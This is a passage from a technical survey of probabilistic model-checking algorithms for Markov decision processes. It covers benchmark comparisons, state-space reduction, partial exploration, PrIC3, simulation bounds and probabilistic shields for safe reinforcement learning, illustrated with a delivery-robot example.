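- for every action in one state of a group, each other state in the group has an action with the same probability of leading to each group.

Bisimulation minimisation merges each group of equivalent states into a single state. With fewer states, each later sweep or LP takes less computation, so the step seems worthwhile. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists an older paper titled *Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking*.

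Hartmanns and colleagues found that on almost all of their 80 instances, finding the groups of states to merge took more time than the smaller model saved, both with ordinary value iteration and with exact policy iteration. This is probably because finding the groups takes repeated passes over the model, as value iteration does. If value iteration needs only a few hundred passes, a smaller model can save little time. The test covers a single implementation, in Storm, and counts the time spent merging against a single question. Merging could still save time for an engineer who uses the same reduced model to answer many questions.

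A simpler reduction did better. If the agent is certain to reach state t from state s whatever it does, both states have the same value, so the reduction removes s. In mcsta, this made value iteration much faster on many instances, but it no longer solved one instance.

Other standard steps had mixed effects. Solving components in order helped the guaranteed methods but made ordinary value iteration in Storm more than 30 times slower on several instances, possibly because those models contain many tiny components. The graph search for states with value 0 consistently slowed value iteration in mcsta on some instances, but a linear program for the minimum probability still needs it.

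### What changes the ranking

The 2023 conference version used 367 instances from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, none of which had non-trivial end components. Several of its conclusions changed when the researchers added new models and updated the solvers.

| Question | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which guaranteed form of value iteration is best? | Optimistic value iteration, the only one tested | No clear winner among three |
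| Does collapsing end components slow solvers down? | No, it helps slightly | Often, depending on the program and model |
| Do more threads help Gurobi? | No noticeable effect | Yes, 55 instances solved instead of 49 |
| How does primal simplex compare with Gurobi's other algorithms? | It solves the fewest instances | It solves the most |
| Are fast LP solvers reliable? | Several give more wrong answers than value iteration | At most one wrong answer each |

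Across all these changes, value iteration and its guaranteed variants did best on general collections, and LP did worse. Finer rankings, such as the order of Gurobi's algorithms, are much less certain.

In the gridworld and end-component collections, which supply 30 of the 80 instances, every reachability query is for a *maximum* probability. The measured overhead of collapsing end components therefore applies to certifying an untrusted agent, but may not apply to computing β.

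The order in which a program stores the states affects its speed. In both tools, value iteration overwrites each estimate as soon as it computes a new one, so later updates in the same sweep can use it. If 1,000 states form a chain that leads to an unsafe state, updating backwards from the end finds every value in one sweep, while updating from the start takes 1,000. On the 80 instances, a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than the default order, which starts near the end. Policy iteration solved nine fewer instances with a random order. The order affected LP least, so a benchmark with a badly ordered model can make LP look better than it is.

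Hardware had a smaller effect. The researchers repeated six configurations on machines one to nine years old, and the overall ranking stayed similar. But two computers with processors from the same manufacturer could differ by up to 40% on individual instances. On more than ten instances, it was not unusual for two algorithms to be 30% apart on one machine and almost equal on another. A published speed advantage of 30% on a few models is therefore weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

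Other researchers can check these results in detail. *Benchmark Data for The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, a repository that Quatmann maintains, contains the original logs, the models and scripts for 114 configurations. Rerunning the main experiments takes several days.

An engineer with one slow model may need to try only four configurations. Choosing the best algorithm for each instance was much faster than using any single algorithm throughout, and Hartmanns and colleagues found that trying these four came close to that ideal on most of the 80 instances. Three are forms of value iteration, one is policy iteration, and none uses linear programming. One of the four is interval iteration in mcsta, the method that gave 12 wrong answers, so it would be wise to check its result with a certificate.

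All these measurements use models that a program can list state by state and hold in memory. The researchers kept only those instances from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set that both tools could build within five minutes. They left out methods that build only part of a model or store it in compressed form. The 20 delivery robots have about a trillion joint states, so every program in the comparison would run out of memory before it started solving.

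## Methods that avoid building the full state space

A program can avoid listing every state by storing the states in compressed form, dropping variables that don't affect whether the system reaches an unsafe state, or building only the part of the model that affects the answer. It can also simulate individual runs or describe the values of all states with one formula. Some of these methods prove a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, while others only estimate that probability.

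### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a series of yes-or-no questions about the variables. It merges identical series of questions and leaves out questions whose answer makes no difference. Suppose two bits record where each of the 20 delivery robots is, and 11 means that the robot has fallen. At least one robot has fallen in all but 3.5 billion of the 1.1 trillion joint states. The diagram for this unsafe set needs only two questions per robot, or 40 in total. A yes to both of a robot's questions means the state is unsafe, and a no to either leads to the next robot.

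A multi-terminal diagram ends in numbers instead of yes or no, so it can also store transition probabilities and the estimates of value iteration. It loses no information, so the result has the same guarantee as the algorithm that runs on it. But the diagram stays small only if many states share numbers. If the 20 robots are identical, the joint risk depends only on how many are still on their way, so 22 values are enough. If every robot has a slightly different risk, each of the million possible groups of robots still on their way can have its own value, and the diagram needs about a million end points.

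Baier and colleagues describe this breakdown, in which the diagram for the estimates degenerates into something like a tree. Hybrid engines therefore compress only the model and keep the estimates in an ordinary list. On a standard collection of randomised distributed algorithms, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, Storm's explicit engine solved models of up to about 130 million states, and its hybrid engine solved one with 2 billion states in 26 minutes. Purely symbolic programs have handled up to 10³⁰ states in seconds for certain classes of system.

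Compression can also make the analysis slower. Batz and colleagues ran Storm on a model of Zeroconf, a protocol devices use to choose network addresses. The model had about 10,000 states. Storm's explicit engine took less than 0.1 seconds, while its decision-diagram engine took almost five minutes.

### Safety abstraction

A safety abstraction leaves out variables that don't affect safety, such as the coins in the simplified Pac-Man game. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues used this idea early on in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), computing the risk of critical decisions on only the safety-relevant fragment of an MDP for Pac-Man and for service robots.

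In their work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state when such a reduction is exact. Whenever two full states map to the same abstract state, they must have:

- the same labels, so that either both are unsafe or neither is;
- the same available actions;
- for each action, the same probability of moving to each abstract state.

These conditions resemble those for bisimulation, but here the designer supplies the grouping, so no program has to search the full model for it.

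An inductive upper bound for the abstract model also gives one for the full model, without the full model being built. Each full state gets the number of its abstract state. An update in the full model averages these numbers over the next states. The average depends only on the probability of moving to each abstract state, which is the same in both models, so the update raises no number in the full model, just as it raises none in the abstract model.

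Now suppose the robot sometimes carries a heavy parcel, which raises its probability of falling on the ramp from 0.03 to 0.05 and lowers its probability of delivering to 0.55. An abstraction that ignores weight breaks the third condition, but we can still use it by giving the probability of falling as a range from 0.03 to 0.05 and assuming the worse end each time. The bound becomes 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, and holds for every parcel. Using this bound would wrongly reject a threshold of 0.07 for a light parcel, whose true β is 0.05.

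Baier and colleagues explain that most abstractions err by overestimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If the abstract model meets a safety bound, so does the full model, but if the abstract model fails, the full model may still meet the bound. Some methods also compute a lower bound, split abstract states where the two bounds are far apart, and then recompute both. For one queueing system, an abstraction built by hand reduced 10²⁷⁸ states to 1.2 million and kept the probability of reaching a target by a deadline accurate to six decimal places.

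A shield computed on an exact abstraction is safe for the full model, but it may forbid some safe policies. Suppose 40% of parcels are express, and the robot takes the short route with those and the detour with the rest. Its overall risk is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07, which meets a threshold of 0.07. A shield that does not distinguish parcel types must block this policy, because the robot takes an action with risk 0.10 when the parcel is express. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore prove optimality only under the extra condition that the history of abstract states and actions determines the full history.

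### Partial exploration

States that are very unlikely to be reached can change β only slightly, even if they are unsafe. Suppose that each time the robot crosses the ramp, it falls with probability 0.0294 and rolls into an unexplored basement with probability 0.0006, while the other probabilities stay the same. Under "always detour", it eventually falls on the ramp with probability 0.0294/0.6 = 0.049 and ends up in the basement with probability 0.0006/0.6 = 0.001. β is therefore between 0.049, if the basement is harmless, and 0.050, if every state in it is unsafe, however many states it has. This is enough to show that some policy meets p = 0.05 and none meets p = 0.045, but deciding whether any policy meets p = 0.0495 would require exploring the basement.

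The lower and upper bounds on the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state can be close even if some policies often enter the unexplored part of the state space. Let L be the minimal probability if all unexplored states are safe, and U the minimal probability if they are all unsafe. If the policy that attains L enters the unexplored part with probability at most 0.001, its probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most L + 0.001 even if all unexplored states are unsafe, so U is also at most L + 0.001. For the maximal probability, the policy to check is the one that attains the maximum when all unexplored states are assumed unsafe.

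Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, turn this into an algorithm. For the maximum, the bounds start at 0 and 1, as in interval iteration. The algorithm then repeats two phases:

1. Simulate a run from the initial state, always taking an action with the highest upper bound, until the run ends.
2. Go back along the run and replace both bounds of each action taken by the averages over its possible next states.

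The algorithm stops when the bounds at the initial state differ by less than ε. The bounds are correct throughout, and the algorithm terminates with probability one. End components could trap a simulated run and, as in interval iteration, keep the bounds from converging, so the algorithm searches for them among the visited states and collapses them while it runs.

Brázdil and colleagues compared their implementation with PRISM's fastest engine on four models. One variant of the simulation draws the next state according to the true transition probabilities, while another moves to the successor state whose two bounds are furthest apart.

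| Model | States | PRISM | True probabilities | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 s | 71.5 s | 3.89 s |
| Wireless network | 5,007,548 | 82.9 s | 0.50 s | 0.43 s |
| FireWire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 s | 9.29 s | 7.90 s |
| "mer", with a deadline | 26,583,064 | 250.7 s | 67.3 s | 2.41 s |

On average, the algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states. PRISM's times include building the whole model, which partial exploration avoids. In the "mer" model, the variant with true probabilities took 10.9 seconds when one parameter was 0.9999 but 67.3 seconds when it was 0.0001, because the simulation then rarely entered some states that mattered. Safety models often contain rare failures, so the choice of the next state matters a great deal in them.

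Baier and colleagues cite an even larger reduction for a mutual exclusion protocol with 10¹³ states. The method reached a precision of 10⁻⁶ after visiting fewer than 2,000 of them. These models suit the method because a few hundred states account for almost all the probability. It would help little with a robot that wanders evenly over a million cells. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites later work that includes PET, a dedicated tool for partial exploration, and its extension to games with random moves.

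### Proving a threshold without the exact value

Checking whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most some threshold p doesn't require computing that probability exactly. PrIC3, an algorithm by Batz and colleagues, tries to prove that the maximum probability is at most p. It adapts IC3, a successful method for showing that a system without probabilities can never reach an unsafe state.

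PrIC3 works with frames. A frame assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm builds a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on that satisfies four conditions:

- F₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere;
- no number falls from one frame to the next;
- every frame gives the initial state at most p;
- one value-iteration update of a frame, here with the maximum over actions, gives at most the next frame.

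Together, these conditions make Fᵢ an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within i steps. If two neighbouring frames are equal, an update raises none of their values. The frame is then an inductive upper bound on the maximum probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so the threshold holds however many steps are allowed.

A new frame gives every state the value 1, so the algorithm has to lower the initial state's value to p. It can do this only if the next states' values in the previous frame average at most p, which creates new obligations for those states. In a worked example, the initial state leads to s₁ and s₂ with probability 1/2 each, and p is 5/9. The values 11/18 and 1/2 average 5/9, but so do 1/9 and 1, and infinitely many other pairs. Because 5/9 is the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state, any such pair other than the true values puts s₁ or s₂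 below its true value, and the proof attempt fails. With p = 9/10, the values don't have to be exact, and the algorithm needs fewer frames.

PrIC3 chooses a split using an oracle, which is a rough estimate of each state's probability of reaching a bad state. The split keeps the ratio between the estimates. For p = 9/10, this gives 0.99 and 0.81, which are in the same ratio as 11/18 and 1/2. In the reported experiments, the oracle came from an LP over at most 5,000 states near the initial state, which counted all states beyond them as bad.

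An attempt may fail because the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds p or because the oracle was poor. PrIC3 then passes the states it has explored to an ordinary model checker. If the maximum in this part of the model exceeds p, so does the maximum in the whole model. Otherwise PrIC3 improves the oracle and tries again, in the worst case until it has covered every state, so a poor oracle can slow PrIC3 down but cannot make its answer wrong.

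Lowering the bound for one state at a time would take too long in a large model, so PrIC3 also tries to lower the bounds for a whole group of states with one formula. Suppose a robot on a bridge moves one step forwards or backwards with probability 1/2 each, falls at position 0 and is safe at position n. The formula 1 − x/n equals 1 at position 0 and 0 at position n, and at every position x in between it equals the average of its values at the two neighbours. It is therefore an inductive upper bound on the probability of falling, and it is as short for a trillion positions as for a thousand.

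Batz and colleagues tested a prototype with limits of 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory. The table gives the prototype's best result, whether it used some kind of formula or none.

| Model | States | Maximum | Threshold | PrIC3 | Storm, explicit engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10¹² | 0.394 | 0.4 | proved in 6.0 s | out of memory |
| Zeroconf | 10⁹ | about 0.55 | 0.75 | proved in 3.4 s | out of memory |
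| Zeroconf | 10⁹ | about 0.55 | 0.52 | no answer | out of memory |
| Zeroconf | 10⁹ | about 0.55 | 0.45 | refuted in under 0.1 s | out of memory |
| Double chain | 10⁷ | 0.00026 | 0.00027 | proved in 281 s | out of time |
| Double chain | 10⁷ | 0.00026 | 0.004 | no answer | out of time |
| File transfer protocol | 10³ | 0.035 | 0.1 | no answer | under 0.1 s |

PrIC3's success depended more on how regular the model was than on its size. Without formulas for groups of states, it proved no threshold on any model with more than about 1,000 states. Batz and colleagues report that a looser threshold generally helps, but on the double chain PrIC3 proved the tight threshold and failed on the loose one. Storm was much faster on most of the models it could hold in memory, so PrIC3 is worth trying mainly when Storm runs out of memory on a large, regular model.

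### Simulating runs

Simulation doesn't require a list of states. An engineer fixes one policy, simulates n independent runs and counts how many reach an unsafe state. If none do and (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p with 95% confidence. This takes 59 runs for p = 0.05, 2,995 for p = 0.001 and about 3 million for p = 10⁻⁶. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states.

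These are minimum numbers, because they assume that no run fails. A policy with a true risk of 0.0005 has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a failure. If some runs fail, the engineer can compute an upper confidence limit from the number of failures. For "always detour", whose true risk is 0.05, 25 falls in 500 runs would give a limit of about 0.069, which is low enough to certify p = 0.07. Certifying p = 0.051 would take about 130,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true risk and the threshold.

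Brázdil and colleagues call rare events one of the main difficulties of simulation. One remedy, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the simulation and gives each one less weight in the result. Simulation without a deadline also requires a rule for ending runs that are still undecided. For example, if the policy can wait on the ramp forever, we can learn little just from the fact that a run has not failed yet.

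The discussion so far concerns a single policy. Simulating many policies and keeping the best gives an upper estimate of β, which may be enough for a designer who needs only one policy that meets the threshold. But this approach cannot show that no policy meets a threshold, and it cannot certify an untrusted agent, because a worse policy may remain untested. If reaching an unsafe state requires one particular combination of 30 two-way choices, a million randomly chosen policies have about a 0.1% chance of including that combination. Brázdil and colleagues note that an earlier method, which improves candidate policies iteratively, does not indicate how far the current candidate is from the optimum.

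Choosing the best policy also biases the estimate. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true risk of 0.10, and each gets 59 runs. About two will finish without a failure by luck, and each will seem to meet p = 0.05, so the engineer has to test the chosen policy again on fresh runs.

A second algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues does bound the maximum over all policies from simulated runs, with a chosen probability δ of being wrong. It changes a bound only after averaging m visits to the same state and action, where

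m = ln(6·|S|·|A|·(1 + |S|·|A|/ε̄)/δ) / (2·ε̄²).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε̄ is the precision of each average. For four states, three actions, ε̄ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, m is about 8.3 million. The algorithm also requires an upper limit on the number of states and a lower limit on the transition probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues prove that it works, but their experiments cover only the version for known transition probabilities.

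### One formula for many states

The bridge formula describes the risk at every position with two coefficients. Approximate linear programming is a general method for finding such formulas. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) applies it to systems with continuous states that should reach a target by a deadline without first leaving a safe set. The paper approximates the maximum probability of success by a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as bell-shaped bumps centred at different points. The LP then has one variable per basis function instead of one per state. The weights in the objective determine where the approximation is close, whereas in the exact LP they do not affect the solution.

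The LP still has one inequality for every state-action pair, so it has infinitely many in a continuous space. A function that satisfies every inequality is a true upper bound on the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state. Since no solver can process infinitely many inequalities, Kariotoglou and colleagues impose only a random sample of them. With high confidence, the solution then violates only a small share of the rest.

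Violating the inequalities at even a small share of states can invalidate the bound. On the bridge with n = 1,000, a sample might include every position from 2 to 999 but miss position 1. A function that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else would then satisfy all the sampled inequalities, because its value at each sampled position equals the average of its values at the neighbouring positions. It gives a risk of 0 from the middle of the bridge, although the true risk is 0.5. If the basis functions can produce such a function, the result of the sampled LP is only an estimate.

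A function that satisfies all the inequalities may give an upper or a lower bound on the risk, depending on the LP. In the LP that Schmid and Lygeros give for the maximum probability of staying safe until a deadline, every feasible function lies at or above the true maximum, so one minus the function is a lower bound on the smallest achievable risk, β. This bound can show that no policy meets a risk threshold, but not that some policy does. Their LP for the minimum probability of staying safe gives an upper bound on the largest risk, which is the bound needed to certify an untrusted agent. An upper bound on β requires an inequality to hold for only one action in each state, a condition that linear constraints can't express. The engineer can instead fix a policy and bound its risk.

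Neural certificates replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the conditions for an inductive upper bound at many sampled states. Like the solution to the sampled LP, the trained network is only an estimate, because the conditions may fail at states that were not sampled. Once a separate check shows that the conditions hold at every state, the network is a true bound, regardless of how it was trained.

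One way to check a continuous space is to use a grid. The network's value at a state must be at least the average of its values after the next step, and the margin is the difference between the two. Suppose the margin changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. If the margin is at least 0.05 at every grid point, it cannot be negative anywhere. With 50 grid points per dimension, this takes 2,500 tests in two dimensions but about 16 billion in six, so the number of tests still grows exponentially with the dimension. Using a finer grid only where the margin is small can reduce the number of tests.

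A learned estimate can be useful even if it never passes such a check. Batz and colleagues suggest that simulation and reinforcement learning, whose own guarantees are weak, could supply good oracles for PrIC3.

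## Training experiments when the transition probabilities are known

A designer usually wants the policy that earns the most reward among those that meet the threshold. A reinforcement learning agent searching for this policy may enter unsafe states while learning. If the designer knows the transition probabilities that affect safety, a program can work out in advance which choices are too risky. The agent then only has to learn where the rewards are.

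### Maximising reward under a threshold

The older solution is a linear programme over expected visits. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for it. Suppose first that reward and cost have the same discount factor γ. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit after k steps counts as γᵏ instead of 1. The LP maximises the sum of R(s)·y(s, a), where R(s) is the reward in state s, over non-negative numbers that satisfy:

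- for every state t, Σ y(t, a) over the actions a equals γ·Σ P(s, a, t)·y(s, a) over all s and a, plus 1 if t is the initial state;
- the expected cost, which is also a weighted sum of the y(s, a), is at most its limit.

With N states, these are N equations and one inequality, so some optimal solution has at most N + 1 positive variables. Every state the agent visits has at least one positive variable, so at most one state has two. Some optimal policy therefore uses no memory and chooses randomly in at most one state.

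A threshold on the reach probability breaks this scheme, because the discounted visits determine the reward but not the undiscounted risk. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.07, the best policy needs both memory and a random choice:

| Kind of policy | Best policy within the threshold | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, no random choice | always detour | 0.683 |
| With memory, no random choice | detour first, then short | 0.724 |
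| Memoryless, random choice | detour with probability 5/7 at every visit | 0.730 |
| With memory and random choice | short with probability 0.4 at the first visit, then always detour | 0.734 |

An LP can still find such a policy if it counts visits separately for each step. Let yₖ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s after k steps and then takes action a. The reward and the risk are both weighted sums of these probabilities, but only the reward's weights include γᵏ. After step K, the agent switches to a policy of minimal risk, so every run still undecided in state t adds β(t) to the risk. If the agent, like the robot, can earn at most 1 in a run, the switch reduces the reward by at most γᴷ. For γ = 0.99, K = 459 keeps the loss below 0.01. Counting each step separately multiplies the number of variables by K, and all the rewards must be known in advance.

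### Filtering one action at a time

Blocking every action that is too risky by itself is simpler, but it lets small risks accumulate. If a filter always allows an action with a 1% risk, an agent that takes it ten times reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. After a hundred uses, the probability is about 63%.

Jansen and colleagues define an action's value as the risk of taking it once and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield allows an action if δ times its value is at most the smallest value of any action in that state, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

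At the junction, the short route has the value 0.10 and the detour 0.05. If δ is at most 0.5, the shield allows the short route at every visit, and the robot may fall with probability 0.10. If δ is larger, the shield never allows the short route, and the risk is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.07, every δ therefore either exceeds the threshold or leaves part of it unused. The rule is also very strict wherever perfect safety is possible. With the "wait" action on the ramp, the smallest value there is 0, so any δ above 0 blocks the crossing and the robot never delivers.

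Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield never removes the safest action, so the agent always has an action available and the minimal risk stays the same. They acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still violate the safety requirement with high probability. They also consider judging each action by the worst that could follow it, which would give a guarantee but could leave some states with no permitted action.

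The experiments measured how much the shield helped a learning agent in Pac-Man over 300 training episodes per maze. The shield used a lookahead of ten steps. An episode counted as a win if the agent collected all the dots before a ghost caught it.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
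| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, including the last, where it rose from −129 to 340. In a second test, with fork-lift robots in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%. These improvements are large but far from a safety guarantee, since a ghost still caught the player in about one in six episodes in the easiest maze.

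Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three or four ghosts to the lookahead, which is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Another possible cause is that they compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine these risks as if they were independent. The best way to avoid one ghost may lead towards another, so the combined risk can be too low.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of lookahead using shields that estimate the transition probabilities during training. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, the figure was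 0%. In another environment, the share of unsafe episodes fell gradually from 47.1% to 1.5% as the lookahead rose from 6 steps to 200, and the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

A longer lookahead does not remove the accumulation problem, because these shields do not account for the risk that the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two consecutive decisions. At each decision, the agent chooses between a harmless action and a risky action that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. At the end, it faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The total risk is 0.1 if it takes no risky action, 0.19 if it takes one and 0.271 if it takes both. Under a threshold of 0.2, the second risky action is acceptable only if the agent chose the harmless action first, and the current state does not record that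 choice.

### Sharing out the margin of a safe policy

Huh and Yang's method of 2020 controls the total risk by starting from a policy that is already safe. Its purpose is to find the safe set, the states from which a policy can keep the risk within a tolerance α, without knowing the transition probabilities. The mechanism is easiest to see when they are known:

1. For the current policy, compute the reach probability V(s) and the expected number of remaining steps T(s) from every state.
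2. Divide the unused margin α − V(s) by T(s) in each state of the current safe set, and let ε be the smallest result.
3. Set L(s) = V(s) + ε·T(s). This is at most α throughout the safe set.
4. Choose a new policy for which the average of L over the next states is never above L(s).

Control theorists call a function like L a Lyapunov function. The same argument as before shows that L is an inductive upper bound for the new policy, so the new policy's risk is also at most α from every state in the old safe set. Huh and Yang conclude that the safe set cannot shrink from one policy to the next.

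For the robot, let α be 0.07 and let the first policy be "always detour", with a risk of 0.05 in both states. An errand then takes 10/3 steps on average from the junction and 7/3 from the ramp. The smaller margin per step is 0.02/(10/3) = 0.006, so L is 0.07 at the junction and 0.064 on the ramp. If the new policy takes the short route with probability q, it must satisfy 0.1·q + 0.064·(1 − q) ≤ 0.07, so q can be at most 1/6. With q = 1/6 at every visit, the actual risk is 0.0625. Repeating the calculation from this policy raises the limit on q to about 0.24, and further rounds bring it closer to 2/7, where the risk is 0.07.

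Huh and Yang use this freedom to explore and to look for safer policies, and their problem has no reward. Even if it had one, the robot could earn at most 0.730 with this method, because the method's policies are memoryless. The guarantee also assumes that V and T contain no approximation error. For large systems, Huh and Yang estimate both with neural networks and replace the constraint with a penalty during training, which does not enforce the constraint exactly.

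### A shield with a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield gives the agent a memory of how much risk it may still take. It works as follows:

1. Compute an inductive upper bound of β, for which they use interval iteration.
2. Add to every state a number q, the remaining risk budget. At the start, q is the threshold p.
3. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities and also declares a budget for every possible next state.
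4. The shield accepts only declarations that meet two conditions. No state's budget may be below the upper bound for that state, and the average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed q.
5. When the next state occurs, its declared budget becomes the new q.

The upper bound for an unsafe state is 1, so the agent must reserve a budget of 1 for it. For the robot with p = 0.07 and the exact values of β, the agent can use its spare budget immediately or save it.

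| Situation | Spend now | Save for later |
|---|---|---|
| First visit to the junction, budget 0.07 | short with probability 0.4, otherwise detour with 0.05 for the ramp | detour, with 0.07 for the ramp |
| Crossing the ramp | 0.05 left for a return to the junction | 0.10 left for a return to the junction |
| Second visit to the junction | only the detour fits the budget | the short route fits the budget |
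| Reward | 0.734 | 0.724 |

In the first plan, the budgets average 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. In the second, the robot returns to the junction in only 40% of its crossings, so the budget grows to 0.10, since 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Both plans have a total risk of 0.07, and a learning agent should discover that the first earns more.

An imprecise upper bound leaves the robot less of its budget for the short route. After the fifth sweep, interval iteration gave a bound of 0.058 in both states. With this bound, the robot has to reserve 0.058 for the ramp and can take the short route with probability at most 2/7 on the first visit. If it reserves only that minimum, its budget is 0.07 again when it returns to the junction, so it faces the same choice. The best reward within this shield is 0.730. An error of 0.008 in the bound therefore reduces the robot's reward by about half a per cent,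 but the shield stays safe.

The pseudocode in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines β with "max", a misprint for the "min" used in the definition and the proofs. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would compute 0.10 for the robot and report that no shield exists for p = 0.07.

### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem is that every memoryless policy in the shielded model reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. A memoryless policy here depends only on the current state and the budget, though the budget carries information about the past. The proof resembles the one for inductive upper bounds. The average budget over all runs starts at p and never rises, and every run that has entered an unsafe state has a budget of 1, so the share of such runs never exceeds p.

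The theorem covers every such policy, including a neural network before its first update. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe this protection during training as one of the strictest guarantees possible in safe reinforcement learning. However, as with the robot's errands, the threshold applies to each episode separately, so an agent with a risk of 0.01 would have about ten unsafe episodes in 1,000 on average.

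The theorem requires a finite MDP, correct transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, and an inductive upper bound that is at most p in the initial state. The MDP may be an abstraction that models only what affects safety. *ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to an agent that learns its risk estimates from experience. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and the paper's theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

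A second theorem concerns reward and has three parts:

- For any inductive upper bound that admits a shield, some memoryless policy in the shielded model is optimal there and makes no random choice among the shield's actions.
- If the bound equals β exactly, this policy earns the most that any policy within the threshold can earn in the original model.
- If some policy has a risk strictly below p, the reward of the optimal shielded policy approaches this maximum as the bound approaches β.

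The first part is consistent with the robot's need for a random choice, because a single action of the shield can itself be a mixture, such as "short with probability 0.4, otherwise detour". The condition in the third part excludes cases without slack, such as the robot with p = 0.05. There, any bound above β at the junction is also above p, so no approximation, however close, produces a shield.

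Both results describe the best policy that exists in the shielded model. They do not show that a learning algorithm finds it.

### Why the agent has to declare its plans

Heck and colleagues prove that, without the agent's declarations, a shield cannot always both keep every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. They define a shield as a mechanism that sees what has happened so far, including the action probabilities at each step, and accepts or replaces the agent's next choice. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no such shield does both.

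In an example with a threshold of 0.5, the system moves to a left or a right state with probability 1/2 each, and in either state the agent can choose certain safety or certain disaster. A policy that chooses disaster on only one side has a risk of 0.5 and is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it on both sides has a risk of 1. The shield observes only the side that occurs. If it permits disaster on both sides, it allows the unacceptable policy, and if it blocks disaster on either side, it interferes with an acceptable one.

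The shield from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this dilemma because the agent divides its budget before it knows which side will occur. The agent can declare 1 for the left and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both.

For agents that make no declarations, Heck and colleagues propose shields with weaker guarantees. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on the branches that did not occur. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it allows disaster on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches and blocks disaster on both sides. It is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

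They get better results by building up a shield from observed behaviour, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. A program then adds recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and keeps an addition only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows still meets the threshold. The order of the records matters, because in the example the shield permits disaster on whichever side appears first and never on the other.

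The program can also extend the shield during training, but only between episodes. If it did so during an episode, it could permit whichever side occurred, and the risk would again be 1. Heck and colleagues found that these shields were much more permissive than the other safe ones, although building a permissive shield can require many recorded histories.

### Experiments with the risk-budget shield

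Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in six simulated environments.

| Environment | States | Actions | Longest episode | Threshold | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 2 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 4 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 4 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, version 1 | 400 | 4 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
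| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 400 | 4 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent fills a data buffer at a fast or a slow rate and loses one point whenever the buffer is empty. The agent becomes unsafe if it uses the fast rate more than 20 times in 40 steps, so the state includes a count of fast-rate uses. In the colour bomb and bridge environments, the agent crosses a grid to a coloured goal worth one point while avoiding bombs or lava, and sometimes slips in a direction it did not choose. The number of states for Pac-Man counts only those in a safety abstraction that leaves out the coins, although the agent still sees and collects them.

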